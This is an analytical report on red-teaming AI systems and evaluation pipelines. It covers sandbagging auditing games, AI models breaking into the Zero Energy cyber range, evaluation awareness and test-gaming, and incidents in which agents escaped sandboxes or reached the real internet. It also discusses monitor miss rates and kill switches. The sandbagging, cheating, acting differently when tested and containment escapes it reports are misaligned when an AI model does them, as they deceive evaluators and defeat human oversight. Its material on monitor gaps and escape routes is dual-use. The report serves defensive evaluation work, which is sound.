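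Changing the prompt was a poor guide because it often improved the harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes even when the new prompt seemed irrelevant. The probes were better and gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the odd habits of other models. The auditors had no good way to separate the two effects, so they gave the probes little weight and didn't act on evidence of a real fault.

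The auditors began the second phase without being told how they had done in the first. They trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and measured whether its score on that test jumped. A sandbagging model already has the ability, so one example may be enough to bring it out, whereas a model that lacks the ability should gain less. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They lowered their probability for Maple from 91% to 49%, just enough to clear it.

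They then ran out of time before training Yew or training any model on the hacking puzzles. Their estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, so they missed the one sandbagging model they had caught before. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it. Anyone who quotes a recall figure should therefore say how much time and access the team had.

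The training method also produced false alarms. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 percentage points on the science questions after training on a single example, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Most models improved to nearly perfect play at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the example.

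Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish between detecting sandbagging and removing it. Training on a correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, though it was an imperfect way to identify them. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to determine whether it sandbagged at first, as long as its score after training reflects what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers do this training before relying on a score.

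It is hard to say **how far these results apply to ordinary models**. The builders trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so there was no visible reasoning that might have revealed it. A model that sandbags as a result of its own reasoning could be easier to catch because that reasoning may be visible, or harder if it adapts to the investigation. Training may also remove the kind of sandbagging the builders used more easily than sandbagging that arises in other ways. Both sandbagging models in the final game were built from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

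The sample is also tiny. Catching one model out of two is consistent with a true recall from about 10% to 90%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general detection rate. The game is much better evidence that a capable team can be confidently wrong.

After the game, the two sides worked together to see whether other methods would have helped. Some looked promising, including further ways of reading a model's internal activity. But by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, which made meaningful signals much easier to recognise. According to the study, these results are weak evidence that the auditors could have won.

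In Anthropic's game, the three teams with the weights succeeded, but AISI's auditors also had the weights and did badly. This may be partly because AISI's builders tried to mislead the auditors and included harmless models to trip them up. Anthropic's successful teams also had the training data, which can contain direct evidence of what a model learned, and AISI's auditors did not. A developer that gives an outside red team the weights but not the training data should probably expect results closer to AISI's.

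### Zero Energy

In tests with planted faults and in auditing games, the organisers know from the start what there is to find. Sometimes a weakness becomes known only later, when a stronger attacker finds a way in that others missed.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

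The designers of the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges planted a weak route for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find a route that the designers had not put there. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and its goal was to take administrative control of the research section.

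Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs from AISI's technical report.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

(An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

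If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only attacker, AISI would have had clean results for a network that two other OpenAI models could break into every time. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. A clean result can therefore go out of date within months, even if the system doesn't change, because attackers improve. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

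The successful models also needed time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, all 12 would have failed, and the best attacker in the test would have scored the same as the one that never succeeded. With a limit of about 15 hours, roughly half would have succeeded. An organiser who has to set a time limit could let a few attempts run much longer than the rest, to check whether more would succeed after the limit.

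According to Zorz, the technical report describes models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This matters for recall because designers have usually defended against known techniques already, so a red team that tries only those techniques will tend to miss the same faults the designers missed.

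It is less clear what the result shows about the experts. Specialists helped to build and review the network, and there were still ways to break in. But checking a design is different from attacking the finished network for 15 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) makes a similar point about reports that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. Those reports compare the time people took to build a test with the time the model took to pass it. To compare human and AI recall, AISI would need to give a human red team the same starting point and goal, and a comparable budget.

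The set-up also had a misconfigured router, which let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. This gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, in effect that of an attacker who already had a foothold but no login details. The next version will test starting with and without a foothold separately.

This fault in the evaluation remained through five months of work and a review. It made the range easier, so the success rates may overstate how well the models can break in from outside. The rates are still good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold, which security exercises commonly assume.

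Other features of the range limit the comparison with a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. One of the network's usual protections was off because it worked poorly in a simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

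Nobody can calculate recall from these figures because the number of routes into Zero Energy is unknown. Twelve successful runs could have used anywhere from one route to twelve. An analyst could list the routes that each run found and apply the two-team formula to the overlap, but runs of one model tend to miss the same routes, so the estimated total would probably be too low. After AISI repairs every route that the models used, a new set of runs would test more directly whether others remain.

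### Whether the defenders noticed

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching the network, so it didn't test whether anyone would have noticed the break-in. Red team exercises on real organisations can test this. It is easier to know what the staff missed than what the red team missed, because the red team can list everything it did but not every weakness in the organisation.

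CISA (2024) describes an attack by its own red team on a US federal agency. The team took complete control of one part of the network but couldn't get from there into the Windows part because it lacked the credentials. In a parallel effort, it got into the Windows network through phishing (tricking staff with deceptive messages). There it found unsecured administrator credentials and used them to take over the whole Windows domain, including the most sensitive systems. It then moved into an outside organisation whose network had a trusted connection to the agency's.

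The agency's defenders never detected the team during the first phase, so their monitoring missed a complete takeover. That may be the most important finding, because an agency that can't detect intruders also can't tell whether a real attacker has used the same weaknesses. A report that listed only the weaknesses, such as the unsecured credentials, would have left it out.

The exercise also shows how easily a red team can miss something. A team that had tried only the first route would have reported that the Windows network withstood the attack, but the second attempt succeeded. There may have been other routes that neither attempt found. CISA's exercise gives good evidence about how well the defenders detect attacks, but very little about what share of the existing weaknesses the red team found.

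To measure detection properly, a red team must keep a timed record of its actions, which the organiser later compares with the alerts. Suppose the team takes 40 actions that the monitoring should flag. If the monitoring flags 10 of them and staff respond in time to stop 4, the miss rate is 75% and the organisation stops 10% of the actions. The organiser can also use the record to work out how long the first response took.

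Detection also depends on how hard the red team tries to hide. Defenders may miss a slow, careful team when they would have caught a clumsier one, so a result of "undetected" is hard to compare between exercises. To address this, the red team can start quietly and become gradually more obvious until somebody notices, which shows the organiser how obvious the activity had to be before it was detected.

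In a web version of the same advisory, CISA recommends that organisations base their monitoring mainly on behaviour and rely less on indicators of compromise, which are known traces of earlier attacks, such as the address of a criminal's server. A monitor that looks only for known traces can do very well on a test made up of old attacks but miss a red team that brings its own tools. CISA also asks software makers to provide logs at no extra charge.

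The same difficulty affects AI monitors. In November 2026, AISI found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers had produced the staged actions they tested it on. A company that quotes a miss rate should therefore say where its staged actions came from, and should test with actions from more than one source.

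## What follows when a red team finds nothing

A company hires a red team to attack the monitor that watches its AI agents. The team stages 300 bad actions, the monitor flags all of them, and the company wants to conclude that the monitor is safe enough to rely on. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The red team was at least as able as the real threat.
2. The team tried enough.
3. Its attempts resembled what will happen in use.
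4. Any AI model in the test behaved as it would outside a test.
5. The system has not changed since.

If one of these five premises is false, the monitor may still be good, but the clean result is much weaker evidence that it is. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true.

How much a clean result should reassure the company also depends on the team's recall. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor has a serious weakness. A clean result lowers that chance to about 23% if the team would find such a weakness 70% of the time, but only to about 44% if the team would find it 20% of the time.

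### How many attempts are enough

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and attempts don't affect one another, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 attempts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, and smaller when *p* is higher. So if all 300 attempts fail, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. For large *n*, this upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

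| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of having seen a weakness that appears once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A team that makes 300 attempts has only a 26% chance of seeing a weakness that appears once in 1,000 attempts. It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

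Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many bad actions or attacks there will be. If a company's agents take 10 bad actions a day, a monitor with a 1% miss rate will miss one about every ten days. A persistent attacker is a bigger problem. At a 1% success rate, 300 more attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the red team's 300 failures don't rule out a system that another 300 attempts would very likely break.

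Human red teams often make far fewer attempts than that. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, expert red teaming takes so much effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. One failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%.

The length of each attempt matters too. A 2026 study listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. On the Zero Energy cyber range, a five-hour limit would have hidden GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break in. So 300 short attempts may be worse evidence than 30 long ones, regardless of the figures in the table.

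### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation treats attempts as random draws from a fixed set, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose a lock has four ten-digit dials, and so 10,000 combinations. A tester who tries 300 random combinations will probably fail to open it, and can correctly conclude that a random guess works no more than about 1% of the time. That figure doesn't help predict what a thief can do if he feels a click when each dial is in the right place, because he needs at most 40 tries.

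Both human and AI attackers can learn by keeping whatever nearly worked and changing the rest. The success rate therefore depends on the method of attack as well as the system, which is why new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than old ones.

An attacker who finds a working attack can also reuse it. The most serious example is a "universal jailbreak", the term that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses for a simple procedure that turns any forbidden question into one the model will answer as if it had no safeguards. Because one such procedure works for every request, an attacker who finds it can have failed thousands of times before without it mattering.

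Similar attempts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a team tries ten variations on each of 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, it has made only 30 independent attempts. The bound on the success rate is then nearly 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give.

A red team can learn from failure too, so 300 attempts by skilled people who adapted each time may be better evidence than 300 random ones, though no formula gives how much better. The calculation is more reliable for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as an agent occasionally misreading an instruction, as long as the tests are a random sample of the agent's real work.

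### Whether the team matched the threat

A company can't judge whether its red team was capable enough until it decides which attackers the system must withstand. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must show that members of its red team are more competent on average than such novices, have competitive resources and are well motivated. A developer could plausibly show all that, but the result would not cover a professional criminal group or a foreign government.

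Testers' motivation is easy to overlook. Feffer and Sinha found that testers with little time sometimes kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and that more difficult areas might have gone untested. A team that earns the same fee whatever it finds has little reason to leave the easy areas. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer pays for reports of successful attacks and also buys attacks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might spend.

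When the threat is the agent, the red team has to be at least as capable as the agent. A developer that tests its containment with today's best model may learn little about the next model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not predict what its successors would do.

### Whether the attempts resembled real use

UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much the model would help an attacker in the others. Tests of monitors have the same problem. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that using only basic attacks can give false confidence.

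OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that removes identifying details from real conversations with a recent model, then replays those conversations with a new model before its release. This is meant to cover more kinds of use, avoid unrepresentative prompts and make the test harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI has used the method to find blind spots in its other evaluations and has also applied it to agents that use tools.

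Replaying ordinary conversations is a good way to find common failures, but it can miss attacks because they are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attack, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A developer therefore needs both a realistic sample and people who attack the system on purpose, even if one of the two finds nothing.

### Whether the model knew it was being tested

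This premise matters whenever the result depends on a model's behaviour. If a red team tempts an agent to misbehave and the agent declines, it may have done so because it recognised the test. The premise doesn't matter when people attack a scoring program directly, since the program can't recognise a test.

Models now often suspect they are being tested. The highest recent figure comes from AISI's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the model, gives a lower figure based on a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines that measure. Apollo, the outside evaluator, counted how often two OpenAI models stated their suspicion.

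| Reported by | Model | What counted as awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases |
| cheema | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made | 43% of audit transcripts |
| Forkast | A version of GPT-5.5 | The model put its awareness into words | 43% of samples |
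| Forkast | GPT-5.6 Sol | The model put its awareness into words | 16% of samples |

The two 43% figures measure different things. Apollo counted words, while Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice. Three earlier Anthropic models scored 6 or more in 32% to 36% of transcripts.

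The rate doesn't always rise from one model to the next; it fell between the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol may have suspected tests less often, or it may only have written about its suspicions less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that test awareness in Chinese models had gone from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

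Hiding a test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

**How awareness affects behaviour** is less clear than how common it is. Anthropic's 43% figure shows that awareness often affected a choice, but not whether the choice was better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. The main objection from cheema is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

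Some experiments indicate that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice chose a line that had seemed especially revealing in earlier work, so the result is a reason to test the effect more widely but doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

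OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models it studied acting safely less often in evaluations than in comparable real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

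These findings can be reconciled, because peralice's added line also told the model what the test measured. A model may behave worse than it would at work if it mistakes a safety test for a puzzle that it must solve by any means, and better if it correctly recognises a test of its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison with real work depends on how closely the two sets of situations match, and real work may have been easier.

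A clean result is harder to interpret when the model often recognises that it is being tested, though this awareness doesn't show that the result is false. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced some alignment evaluation results. Apollo Research (2026) expects awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing it.

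Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a bad action as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. But a model that behaved well when it suspected a simulation might have behaved differently if it had thought the setting was real. For example, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

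### What has changed since the test

A clean result applies to the version that the team attacked. UK AISI suggests testing again after a significant change to the system, such as a model update, a new tool or access to web search, and when outsiders develop new ways to get more out of a model or get past its safeguards. A developer can easily miss these outside developments because its own system hasn't changed. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Teams that reported clean results before then did not have that technique.

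A monitor can also get worse without any change to its code if the agent it watches changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that help monitors catch frontier models are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

### The "security theater" criticism

Some critics doubt that developers' red teaming supports the reassurance developers draw from it. Feffer and Sinha accept that red teaming is a valuable broad idea and that companies may use it effectively in private. But they argue that offering it as an answer to every regulatory worry about a model's safety "verges on security theater" because it does more to soothe regulators than to solve a definite problem.

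Feffer and Sinha draw partly on six exercises from the early years of AI red teaming, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half produced public examples of what the testers found. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the risks. Feffer and Sinha warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as assurance without saying what it found or fixed.

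They also think the people involved are in a poor position to stop a release. An internal team may never recommend stopping one because of conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but have no power to enforce it. Each exercise also covers only some weaknesses. For example, a method that catches abusive text may miss that a model will help with phishing.

Red teaming blocked no release in the six cases, but this is weak evidence against it, because a developer that repairs every serious fault has no reason to cancel a release. The public record had too little detail to show whether red teaming worked or made no difference. The cases also came from public reports and news stories, and Feffer and Sinha don't present them as a representative sample. They add that in all six, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

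Defenders of red teaming reply that it exists to find faults, not to certify that there are none. Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current exercises work. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend the practice because it imitates real attacks on whole systems, which model benchmarks don't do. Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and only a small part of a fuller set of tools. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it considered such evaluations critical for encouraging developers to improve safety.

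On this view, a red team that finds a broken scorer has done its job even if it misses ten other faults. Treating its work as certification could make it worse at finding faults. Feffer and Sinha cite earlier researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that people may share less about possible weaknesses if others treat it as one.

The reply is right about what red teaming does well, but it doesn't answer the criticism, which is about how companies and regulators use the results. If red teaming's only purpose is to find faults, a developer should not cite a clean result as a reason to release a model. But developers do need some reason to believe that their safeguards work, and under the EU code they are expected to have tested those safeguards under attack. It is therefore useful to ask how much a particular clean result supports, and to answer that, the developer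 has to write down its argument.

### Giving a clean result a limited meaning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and describes two forms. In an inability case, developers argue that a model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, they accept that it can but argue that protective measures will prevent the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) noted that developers relied largely on inability arguments at the time. As models become able to break into well-defended networks, inability arguments stop working for hacking, and developers have to rely more on safeguards and monitors.

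UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for assessing safeguards against misuse:

- State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what the developer is assuming.
- List the planned safeguards, including those that limit who can use the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
- Gather evidence that they work, from red teaming and other tests, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
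- Plan regular reassessment.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are enough, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

"We found nothing" can't pass the first step, because it specifies no attacker and no requirement. But the steps don't specify how much evidence a developer needs. UK AISI worked on that problem with outside researchers, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the result, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

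In the example, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member tries to get help with those requests, and the developer records how many the member has fulfilled over time. If the system would have banned a member's account, the member can carry on but receives a time penalty, based on a separate estimate of how long it takes to get round a ban. The developer combines the results into an estimate of the effort a misuser would need. It then estimates how much the AI assistant adds to the risk of large-scale harm, using a model of how much time novices are willing to spend, and compares that estimate with a threshold chosen in advance.

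The red team's result therefore measures delay and doesn't establish that the system is safe. Suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours and none gets any help. By the same arithmetic as before, the developer still can't rule out that about a quarter of equally able people would succeed in that time. It also has no successes to use in estimating what would happen after 40 hours. That matters because Clymer and colleagues are concerned with people who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause harm, and some of those people might accept a 40-hour delay.

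The argument also holds only for a limited time. The developer must keep testing after release and be able to reduce the risk within a set period. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an arbitrary placeholder. The evaluation therefore has to bound the risk one month ahead, including the worst case in which safeguards suddenly fail. If new attacks push the risk estimate towards the threshold, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

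The case includes several of the premises from the start of this section as explicit claims that a critic can challenge. One is that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment, which is harder to defend given the evidence on awareness. The numbers are also only as reliable as their inputs, and the misuse model relies partly on experts' judgements about how novices behave. A precise risk estimate could therefore give false reassurance if readers see the final figure but not the guesses behind it.

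A company could state a clean result for a monitor in the same way that Clymer and colleagues made their case for safeguards against misuse by novices. It might write that four people with the monitor's source code spent 200 hours trying to get a theft of customer data past it, and that none succeeded. The statement would apply only to that kind of theft and that version of the monitor, and only until the company connected a more capable agent.

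## What a red-team programme for an evaluation pipeline should contain

When a developer calls a new model safer than the last one, it means the new model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes this point and adds that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". An evaluator that publishes such scores should therefore look for faults in its own pipeline before others rely on the results.

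Official guidance supports some parts of a red-team programme for an evaluation pipeline, evaluators' practice supports others, and a few have little support beyond argument.

| Part | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the pipeline | Nobody tests a component because nobody listed it | An argument, helped by AISI's published platform design |
| Threat model that includes the tested model | The team plans for outsiders, but the agent attacks the test | Official guidance |
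| Rules of engagement, with authority to stop | The exercise harms a stranger, or staff let a bad run continue | Official guidance and security practice |
| Separate tests of five parts | One working part hides a fault in another | Official guidance for isolation and alerts, evaluators' practice for the rest |
| Seeded faults | The team finds little, and nobody knows how much it missed | An argument, with some research behind it |
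| Protected records | An agent or a person changes the evidence | Evaluators' practice, in part |
| Severity ratings | A serious fault waits behind trivial ones | Official guidance, which leaves the scale open |
| Repair deadlines | A known fault stays in use | US military rules for cyber risks, otherwise an argument |
| Retests | People apply an old result to a new system | Evaluators' advice |
| Disclosure | Other evaluators keep using the same faulty part | Official guidance on incidents, and company practice |

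### The inventory and the threat model

An evaluator can start its inventory from AISI's *Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), which divides an evaluation platform into five layers. "Evaluate" is the software that sets and scores tasks, and "Isolate" is the containment around each run. "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. "Run" covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and "Scale" is the hosting for very large downloadable models.

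For every part in each layer, the inventory should give its owner, its version, what depends on it, and when it was last attacked. It should also list the people who answer alerts and the person who chooses which figure to publish, since either can spoil a result that the software got right.

A red-team programme should pay special attention to parts that several evaluators share, such as Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and METR built its platform on it. A fault in Inspect could therefore affect three evaluators that look independent. More than 240 people have contributed to the software, which gives a fault more chances to be found. An evaluator that asks a second organisation to confirm a score should still find out whether both used the same software.

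The threat model should start with what the tested model can read, change and contact during a run, and what it would gain by doing so. The team should ask the same about many copies of the model working together, because a team that considers only one agent in one run would not look for communication between tasks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its own containment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate.

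The threat model should also include outsiders, because an evaluator with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security research institute, studied how to secure that access. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes RUSI researcher Louise Marie Hurel as saying that the risks are still poorly mapped. These risks include leaks of intellectual property, damage to the model and exploitation by state-backed attackers.

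### Rules of engagement

The rules must limit both the red team and the agent under test. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review covers how the two sides agree on scope, and when testers may have internet access or weaker safeguards. It also covers isolation, login credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. The review is not a finished standard, but its topics would make good headings for a written agreement.

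The instructions in AISI's July test listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but left out the open internet. Good rules cover every channel an agent can reach, including one provided only for downloading tools.

Another incident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular told the models that they were offline, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. One target's made-up name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. An evaluator can avoid such a match by using only names that internet standards reserve for testing. It must also check whether the models can reach the internet.

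Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop a run without asking permission. The senior leaders who authorise and govern these tests, the main audience for ASD's guidance, can grant that authority in advance. They should also decide what happens when staff are unsure. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue after an alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company had a stricter rule, under which it halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. A small evaluator could adopt that rule at almost no cost.

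### Five separate tests

A single end-to-end exercise can miss faults. If the isolation holds, for instance, the monitor has no escape to detect, and the team doesn't learn whether staff would have responded. It is better to test each part separately, staging any event that the other parts would normally prevent.

| Test | Questions | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task rules | Can an agent finish the task honestly? Do the rules cover every tool? | A solution that stays within the rules, and the exact instructions |
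| Scoring | Does a wrong answer ever pass, or a right one fail? | Known good and bad answers, with the score each received |
| Logs | Does every action appear? Could an agent change the record? | A timed list of staged actions beside the log |
| Isolation | What can an agent reach? What stops it if one barrier fails? | Every destination the team tried, and the result |
| Alert handling | Who read the alert, and what did they decide? | The times of the alert, first reading, decision and halt |

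The test of task rules should come early because it takes little effort and prevents other problems. Impossible tasks played a part in both of the July incidents. One solution within the rules, by a person or a simple program, proves that a task is possible. The evaluator has to repeat this check whenever it changes the task or its tools.

To test the scoring, the team needs wrong answers that look right, as well as obvious failures. An AI scorer needs to be tested on more of them than a simple program does, because its mistakes are harder to predict. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of AI scorers. It has also released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their containers. The team could use this benchmark as a first check on isolation, but should then look for escapes it doesn't cover.

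Evaluators can also compare their methods with other countries' practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU.

The alert test should include a weekend. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's July test began on a Saturday, and the security team noticed it the following Tuesday. OpenAI's September escape also happened on a weekend.

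### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and promised three changes before resuming them. It reported on 1 October that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

- **Tighter limits on internet access** address the danger that an agent with an attacker's tools will use them on strangers.
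- **Live monitoring of evaluations** addresses the three days in which nobody noticed.
- **A reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments** addresses faults such as the prompt that made the task look impossible.

These changes match the failures well. A red team could now replay the July behaviour in a simulation and record which control stops it and after how many minutes. If the internet limits stop it immediately, the team should lift them in the simulation and check whether the monitoring works without them.

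OpenAI changed more, partly because it trains models as well as testing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The details appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the job automatically.

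Continual testing suits containment because every new service or setting can open a gap. But OpenAI's attacking models may share blind spots with the models they help contain, which is a reason to add outside attackers. A model in training may also become more capable than its testers, so OpenAI still needs its monitoring even when the red team finds nothing.

The monitoring faced a real incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration fault to get limited internet access. The system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

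OpenAI now has a faster switch, described in *Control Room*: a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers writing their own stop functions. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from stored permission checks.

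In September, the switch would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours if staff spent most of that time finding and shutting down processes, but very little if they spent it deciding whether to halt. An exercise should therefore time the decision separately from the halt.

Stopping runs can also distort a score. If a monitor mostly halts runs in which the model cheats, and the evaluator excludes them, the remaining runs no longer represent the model's behaviour. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such a choice can matter. An evaluator should decide beforehand how to count halted runs, record every one, and publish how many there were.

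### From a finding to a repair

**Seeded faults.** Somebody outside the red team should plant faults in a copy of the pipeline and keep a sealed list of them. In the live pipeline, a faulty scorer could corrupt a published result, and a gap in the isolation could let an agent escape.

**Protected records.** An agent that can edit its own log can mislead the scorer, the monitor and the red team. The evaluator should keep a second record where the agent can't reach it. AISI's "Connect" layer allows this, because every call to a model provider passes through it and the organisation can audit those calls. A reviewer can then compare the calls with the transcript and investigate any differences. The same protection should cover the red team's notes, including those on failed attempts, so that nobody can remove an awkward finding.

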